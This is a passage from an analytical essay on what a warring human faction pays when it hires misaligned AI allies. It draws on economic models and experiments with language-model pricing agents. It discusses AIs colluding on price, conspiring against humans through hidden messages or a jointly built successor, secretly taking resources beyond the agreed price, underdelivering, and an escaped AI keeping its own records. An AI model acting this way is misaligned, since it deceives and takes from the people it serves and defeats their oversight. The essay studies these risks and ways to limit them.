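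Secret offers help the factions too, because Y can't punish a price cut it doesn't know about. The δ that two AIs need to avoid undercutting each other rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if each notices only half of the other's cuts, and to 0.91 if each notices only a tenth, according to a formula in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

With only two factions, though, Y would soon notice that its customer had left. Secrecy is more useful if Y can't tell whether X took the customer or both factions stopped buying for a while. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, sellers in this position start a temporary price war whenever they lose their sales, then return to the high price. If δ is 0.9, this strategy can sustain the high price only while the chance that both factions stop buying is below about 44% per round.

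An impatient AI can also undermine the arrangement. An AI that expects its developers to find it within days has little reason to protect next month's price. Its rivals may be able to keep it from undercutting them by giving it a larger share of the sales. Suppose two of three AIs have a δ of 0.9. Each of those two will accept 10% of the sales, which leaves 80% for the third. That share is enough to keep the third AI from undercutting the others unless its δ is below 0.2.

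Today's token market has some features that favour collusion. Companies sell in tiny amounts all day, publish their prices and can change them overnight, so a rival can respond to a price cut almost immediately. But Ivaldi and colleagues also find that collusion is unlikely where new sellers can enter easily or where innovation can suddenly put one seller ahead. Anyone with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, and the leading models change every few months. The long fall in token prices suggests that these conditions have mostly prevented collusion so far.

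### Language models that set prices

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that software can learn to collude without instructions. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. They kept prices high by answering a price cut with several rounds of low prices, then gradually raising prices again. But the programs needed long training, and a competitor could exploit them.

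Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two pricing agents in the same market and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, but they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

Small changes to the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices, which were lower when the instructions mentioned that a firm could sell more by charging less. Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that reasoning about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices. The paper's August 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2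 with a high level of reasoning.

In these experiments, the competing agents usually ran the same model. Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also tested markets that mixed models, using the cheapest from each of four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each market had four sellers, who either all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of the eleven possible combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

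The agents could not communicate. In each period they saw the last 20 periods' prices, their own sales and profits, and a short plan and insight they had written the period before. Buyers followed the logit formula, and cost and tastes were the same as in the standard test market described earlier, so competing sellers would charge 1.33 and a cartel would charge 2.05.

Lee measured collusion with an index based on profits in the last 50 periods:

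index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the sellers earned what they would under competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a cartel would.

| Sellers | Index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
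| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Very high prices can produce a low score, just as low prices can. If all four sellers charged 3.00, the score would be about −0.40, the same as if they all charged 1.14. The GPT-only markets had the lowest score and the highest average price of all. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3, far above what a cartel would charge, and drove most buyers away. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices.

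In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices also stayed at 3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half what it would have earned by competing.

The runs behind the fully mixed market's average of 0.02 also varied widely. Ten ended near the competitive level, seven were partly collusive and three came close to a cartel's profits. This market was less collusive than the average same-model market, but on Lee's main test the difference is no longer significant after correcting for the seven mixed combinations (p = 0.117).

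### Who raised the price and who profited

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were in the mix seemed to matter more, and pairs that included Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. Gemini started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods, then barely changed them.

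Gemini gained less from this than its partners did. In the markets they shared, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek agents a score of 0.87 and the Gemini agents 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than any partner, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned the least. When all four competed, Claude scored slightly higher than DeepSeek, at 0.16 against 0.12.

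After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. In the theory, fear of punishment keeps prices high, but here they stayed high largely because the agents had stopped reacting. A rival could therefore charge a little less without starting a price war. A faction might be able to upset this arrangement just by asking each AI for a better offer.

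### More sellers and less information

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, using agents that all ran the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, so this comparison understates how far the larger groups' prices were above the competitive price for their size. The last column corrects for this using the logit formula.

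| Number of sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Adding a third seller raised the price, and only the fourth and fifth lowered it. Keppo and colleagues told the agents to use a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, well above the 0.8 that five identical sellers would need to sustain a cartel. The five agents still didn't find a stable high price within 1,000 periods, so AIs that are patient enough to collude may still fail to do so.

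Pairing a patient agent with one that cared only about the current period reduced the markup from 22% to 10%. Hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents reduced it to 7%. Both results fit the theory. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the markup, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) also found that information matters. The study mostly used a market in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer, as in the running example. Agents that saw every past price and set a new one each period kept prices high, leaving buyers with 15% of the gains from trade. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, competed so hard that buyers kept 95%.

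To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with logit demand. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the markup, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Changing how the agents stated their prices made little difference.

But less information didn't always produce competition. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that it could charge a high price as long as it stayed below the rival. It earned 71% of the profit late in the run. Prices rose and fell repeatedly in a run with three sellers, while four sellers in another run settled at the highest price allowed and shared the profit equally. One run of each isn't enough to conclude that four AIs collude better than three.

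AIs can also avoid competing by dividing the customers. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that chose how much of several products to sell. In earlier experiments of this kind, each agent withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. Half of the new runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban didn't reliably help, but a system that detected collusion and imposed penalties cut the share of such runs to 5.6%. According to Lee's summary, pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. X and Y could divide the factions the same way, with X leaving B to Y and Y leaving A to X.

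### How far the experiments apply to a war

In all these experiments, the agents worked for imaginary firms. Nobody has tested AIs that sell their own help and keep the payment for their own aims. Such an AI might care less about money than these agents were told to, or be more patient than any firm.

Most of the models were also small, and Lee set their reasoning as low as each provider allowed. Stronger models may collude either more or less. *EconEvals* (2025) tested larger ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they varied widely in how much they colluded. It reports less collusion by GPT-5 at its default setting than Fish and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, but the two experiments also differed in design.

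The buyers in the experiments were a formula, so they couldn't hide an offer, place one large order or play one seller off against another, as a faction could. The agents also had hundreds of periods to settle on a price. An AI ally might have only a few contracts before the war ended, so the experiments probably overstate how well AIs would collude in a short war. They are a better guide to a long rivalry with regular purchases.

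### Would the AIs side with each other against humans?

Some writers on AI risk expect misaligned AIs to join forces against all humans and divide what they take, rather than undercut each other. If so, a faction could not protect itself by finding a second AI, because both would be working against it.

One argument that AIs wouldn't undercut each other is that they could negotiate with each other much faster than with people. A faction trying to play them off against each other would be like a small tribe trying to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers. The powers may hate each other, but they meet each other more often than they meet the tribe and understand each other better, so they can reach a settlement that leaves the tribe worse off. AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text, or inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere. They could also build a successor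 that pursued a mixture of their aims. Humans couldn't join such a deal if they had no way to verify what the successor would do.

AIs may also have a reason not to undercut each other, especially if they are nearly identical. Suppose X is so similar to Y that it expects Y to make the same choice. If X cuts its price from 40 to 39, it expects Y to charge 39 too, so X would gain no customers and keep 37 instead of 38. X then has no reason to undercut Y, even if there is only one contract and they will never compete again. Their similarity makes the AIs interchangeable to a faction, but it could also keep their prices high.

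The experiments so far give this argument little support. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study, pairs of the same model didn't collude more than mixed pairs. But experiments on small models that don't know who their rivals are can't test the argument properly, because a more capable AI might recognise a copy of itself and reason about what the copy would do.

The main objection is that AIs with different aims are rivals too, and one of them may gain by changing sides. Suppose three AIs plan to overthrow humanity and share everything equally. Humans offer one of them 80% of everything to help defeat the other two. If it thinks either plan would succeed, it should accept if it sees at least a 42% chance that the humans will keep their promise, because 42% of 80% is about a third. With ten AIs in the plot, a 12.5% chance would be enough. A larger conspiracy, like a larger cartel, is easier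 to break because each member's share is smaller.

An AI with modest wants might change sides for much less. Humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, while conspirators who plan to break the law have to trust each other after they win, and revolutionaries have often turned on one another at that point. The colonial comparison is less one-sided than it first appears, because rival powers fought each other and allied with local peoples. That usually didn't save those peoples, though some did much better than others.

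People who expect the AIs to unite reply that humans may not make a good offer in time, even if it would save them. The AIs could also arrange for each to hold some power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. And if one AI accused the others of plotting, humans might be unable to tell which was lying. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks it might be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones. On that view, rivalry between the strongest AIs is a poor substitute for at least one that humans can trust.

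A war between humans gives an AI more chances to leave such a conspiracy, because each faction would reward it for helping. But a faction can promise only what it will control if it wins, so its offer may be worth less than one from a united humanity.

The AIs would also need to remember what they had agreed. Many AI systems today keep no record from one task to the next, so they couldn't tell which rival had broken a deal or undercut them last month. But an escaped AI that ran its own servers could keep whatever records it liked.

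## Look for payment taken outside the agreed price

The prices so far cover only what a faction agreed to give an AI. An AI with its own aims might also take resources or influence that the faction never agreed to give, and the faction might not notice. The price should include these losses, because they are part of what the faction gives up. For example, if a faction agrees to give 2 and loses another 12 without noticing, the full price is 14.

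### Cheap rooms and expensive extras

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, study firms whose customers overlook part of the bill. They imagine that Hilton spends $100 to supply a hotel room. Guests choose a hotel by its room rate, then spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Because of this extra $20, competing hotels cut the room rate to $80. Hilton makes no profit, and a guest who chose a room advertised at $80 pays $100 in total.

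Real buyers do overlook such costs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs ten times as much as the printer over its life.

If every buyer overlooks the charge and all sellers are alike, competition leads to

visible price = cost − hidden charge

In the running example, an AI that expects to take 12 unnoticed can bid 2 − 12 = −10, which means it can pay the faction 10 for the job and still break even. An honest rival has to ask for 2. But a negative bid doesn't prove dishonesty, because an AI may also bid below cost if it expects the faction to become dependent on it.

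The dishonest AI only has to bid low enough to win:

| The two AIs | Winning bid | Hidden take | The faction pays in total | The winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One honest, one takes 12 | just under 2 | 12 | almost 14 | almost 12 |
| Both take 12 | −10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| One takes 12, one takes 20 | just under −10 | 20 | almost 10 | almost 8 |

A hidden take lets an AI charge less for its help, just as a lower cost would. The AI that can take more wins the faction's business and keeps the difference between its take and its rival's. If both would take the same amount, competition makes them give it all back in advance through lower prices.

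If neither AI has any money, the bidding stops at 0, and a faction that loses 12 to the winner has paid 12 in total. The faction may also lose more than the AI gains. Suppose the AI takes something worth 12 to it, and this does 30 of damage to the faction's war effort. If the AI bid −10, meaning it pays the faction 10, the faction is still 20 worse off.

### More bidders, worse winners

A faction that chooses by price alone will tend to hire the AI with the most to take, and having more AIs to choose from makes this worse. Suppose each AI's hidden take is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. With n AIs, the largest take averages 20n ÷ (n + 1) and the second largest 20(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1). The winning bid is 2 minus the second largest. These figures are inferred from the running example:

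| Number of AIs | Winner's average take | Total price if each unit taken costs the faction 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 22 | 35.3 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 22 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 3.8 | 22 | 40.2 |

When the faction loses only what the AI gains, extra bidders help the faction because they force the winner to give back more in advance. When the faction loses twice what the AI gains, extra bidders make no difference. When it loses three times as much, extra bidders hurt the faction, and with ten AIs it pays slightly more than the 40 that the help is worth.

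### If the faction sees it coming

If a faction knows that X will take 12 outside the agreed price, it can add 12 to X's bid before comparing it with Y's. X's bid of −10 is then no better than a bid of 2 from an AI that takes nothing extra, and it is worse if X's taking does any further damage.

The faction usually won't know which AIs are honest. It could reject every bid below cost, but a dishonest AI would then ask for 2, as an honest one does, and keep the whole 12. If half of all AIs are dishonest, help priced at 2 costs the faction 8 on average.

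The faction could instead take precautions. If it can prevent the hidden take at a cost of 4, it can accept X's price of −10 and come out 6 ahead, which is better than paying Y 2. Gabaix and Laibson find that such precautions discourage honest sellers from warning customers. In their example, a guest who learns about Hilton's extras can avoid them with $10 worth of inconvenience. The guest then gets the room for $90 in all and has no reason to move to an honest hotel that charges $100. The honest hotel therefore gains no customers by exposing Hilton, and Y would gain none by exposing X.

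X can't afford many customers like that. In the model, the visible price falls only by the hidden charge multiplied by the share of buyers who overlook it. Sellers keep the charge hidden if that share exceeds the cost of avoiding the charge divided by the charge, which here is 4 ÷ 12, or a third. If A takes precautions and B doesn't, the share is one half and the visible price is 2 − 6 = −4. In total, A pays −4 + 4 = 0 and B pays −4 + 12 = 8.

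Hotels usually can't tell which guests will avoid the extras, but an AI that negotiates with each faction separately might be able to tell which factions will. It would then offer A no discount, and A would do better to hire an honest AI if it could identify one.

A faction that can't identify a dishonest AI can still limit what any AI is able to take. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who consults an AI without knowing whether it wants to help or hurt. The designer limits the harm by restricting the AI's information and its freedom to decide, but these restrictions also make a friendly AI less useful. Suppose they lower the value of the help from 40 to 35 and the most the AI can take from 12 to 3. The faction gives up 5 for certain to save 9 if the AI is dishonest, so the restrictions are worthwhile if the faction thinks the chance of dishonesty is above about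 56%.

### How misaligned AIs can cancel each other out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is much more hopeful. It shows that a user who can choose among several misaligned AIs may do nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned one.

In one of their examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who both know whether the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if the judge convicts an innocent one, and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if the judge acquits a guilty one, and nothing for a conviction. Neither lawyer wants what the judge wants, but their two payoffs always add up to the judge's.

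In the general model, a user must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. Several AIs know more, and each has its own preferences about what the user does. Each AI first commits to a way of answering questions, much as a developer releases a model with fixed weights. The user examines them all and responds as well as possible. In the version closest to a faction hiring an ally, the user evaluates the AIs for a period and then picks the single best one.

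The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's own. On a scale from 0 to 1, let ε be the largest gap between the two, ignoring any constant difference. In any equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the user then gets at least

what a perfectly aligned AI would provide − 2ε

To see why, take two AIs with equal weights and ε = 0. Suppose the user is getting 0.2 less than an aligned AI would provide. If either AI switched to behaving like an aligned one, the user would choose it and gain 0.2. The AIs' average payoff would also rise by 0.2, so at least one of them would gain by switching, and the shortfall can't last. If 1 on this scale represents the prize of 100, an ε of 0.03 limits a faction's loss to 6.

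This works only if the AIs take account of each other. If the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and each lawyer plans as though the judge will hear nobody else, the judge averages about 1.67. Competition between the lawyers raises this average to the full 2.

### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether such an average exists. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 versions of a prompt about judging right and wrong, and had each version score 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of these scores predicted the original prompt's scores with about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a similar test with people's film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. Equal weights did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter, although the theory doesn't require the user to know them.

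They also compared nine language models with people who had answered real opinion surveys. A weighted combination of the models again matched a person's answers better than any single model did.

The researchers tested the theoretical guarantee by simulating the hiring game with up to six AIs and small tables of invented or film-based preferences. The user always did at least as well as guaranteed, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second AI brought a significant gain.

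These tests are better evidence for the condition than for its use in a war. The "AIs" in the first two tests were one model given different instructions, and none of the models was pursuing its own aim against the user.

### Why the two results differ

In the hopeful model, the user sees how each AI will behave before choosing one. A faction that could do this would add whatever an AI planned to take secretly to that AI's bid, so a dishonest AI would lose its advantage. The customers in Gabaix and Laibson's model compare only the parts of an offer they can see, so competition improves those parts but not the hidden ones.

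The hopeful model also assumes that the AIs can't change their behaviour once the user has chosen, and that they affect the outcome only through what they say. Neither assumption fits an ally that acts for a faction and learns as it goes. Collina and colleagues expect that future AIs with more memory may need to be modelled without the first assumption.

A war adds another difficulty because it has two users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users, but it requires that each AI's aims split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's results depend only on what that user does. Neither condition holds in the running example, because A's chance of winning depends on B's strength as much as its own, and an AI that wants A to win therefore cares about the strength of both sides.

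Even when the aims split, the guarantee can fail if each AI must treat all users alike. Suppose X would like to inform faction A but cares more about keeping faction B ignorant, while Y would like to inform B but cares more about keeping A ignorant. If every answer reaches both factions, both AIs do best by saying nothing useful, so neither faction learns anything. If each AI can answer the factions separately, X informs A and Y informs B. An open-weight model behaves the same way for everyone who downloads it, so it can't answer the factions separately.

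### What nearly identical AIs have in common

The condition fails when the AIs share a flaw. If X would push a faction's decision 9 units too far in one direction and Y 9 units too far in the other, an equal mixture of the two has no bias. But if X pushes by 9 and Y by 3 in the same direction, no mixture has a bias below 3, and adding more AIs like them won't help. Likewise, if every available AI aims to take something from the faction, every average of their aims includes taking something from it.

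Similarity among the AIs keeps the agreed price low for the faction, but it also makes their flaws less likely to cancel out.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could arise by itself if developers all aim at the user's interests and miss in independent, random ways. By their formula, for a decision with ten options and ten possible states of the world, about 415 AIs are enough to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula weights all the AIs equally, so a well-chosen mixture might need far fewer. If the developers all miss in the same direction, adding more AIs will not satisfy the condition.

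Current models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Averaging three forecasts with independent errors of equal size would reduce the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.78, the reduction would be about 8%, and averaging more forecasts could never raise it above 12%. Some of the correlation may come from questions whose answers were in the training data.

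*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) had models rate transcripts of school lessons, and the models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with those of human experts. A faction that checked one model's judgement against another's could easily mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimated excess agreement between models can almost disappear when researchers change their assumption about how often independent models would agree, or choose different models and questions. Shared mistakes also don't prove shared aims, though similar training might produce both. Two AIs could misjudge the same forecast and still have very different aims.

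A faction that wants AIs with different flaws should do more than hire from different companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by testing how well a computer could compress two models' texts together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

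### Checking what the AI delivered

An AI can also overcharge by delivering less than it promised. Suppose A pays for help that gives strength 9 but gets only 7, while B has 9. A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 44%, which costs A 6.25.

How easily a faction can catch an AI taking extra payment depends on what the faction bought. It can check immediately whether a program runs or a piece of evidence is genuine, but it may not learn until after the war, if ever, whether a campaign plan was the best the AI could do. A promise to take nothing is even harder to check, because an AI that has given up one opportunity may be saving another for later.

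The faction could hold back part of the payment until it has checked the work. Suppose X can take 12, and the faction has a 50% chance of finding out and cancelling the deferred payment. Taking the 12 would lose X half of that payment on average, so X will behave only if the payment is at least 24. If X also sees only a 50% chance that the faction will pay at all, the faction has to promise 48, which is more than the help is worth.

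A deferred payment of 24 gives even an honest AI a rent of 22, and competition can't easily remove it. If Y offers to work for a deferred payment of 10, the faction should refuse, because Y would have too little to lose by cheating. The AI could instead put down a deposit of 22 and get it back with the payment, but only if it has assets. The faction may also decide not to prevent cheating, since paying 2 and losing 12 comes to 14, which is less than 24. A deferred payment of 24 makes sense only if the take would do the faction more than 22 of damage.

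The faction is unlikely to save much by bluffing about its ability to check the AI's work. An AI that knows enough to judge whether the faction's promises are genuine probably also knows which of its own work people can check.

Present models also don't necessarily do better work when offered more. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether models gave better answers when the reward for high quality was an outcome they had said they strongly preferred. In every task and for every model, the answers were no better than when the reward was something the model disliked, or when there was no reward. A future AI with firmer aims might respond differently.

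An AI may also stop keeping its promise before the war ends, because its aims could change as it learns. Short contracts let the faction check the work and renew the terms before much can go wrong, but they also make tacit collusion easier.

The faction could pay a second AI, Y, to check the first, X. If Y charges 2 and would miss X's take 30% of the time, the expected loss falls from 12 to 3.6, and the faction saves 6.4 after paying Y. If Y shares X's blind spots and would miss the take 90% of the time, the expected loss falls only to 10.8, a saving of 1.2, which is less than Y's fee.
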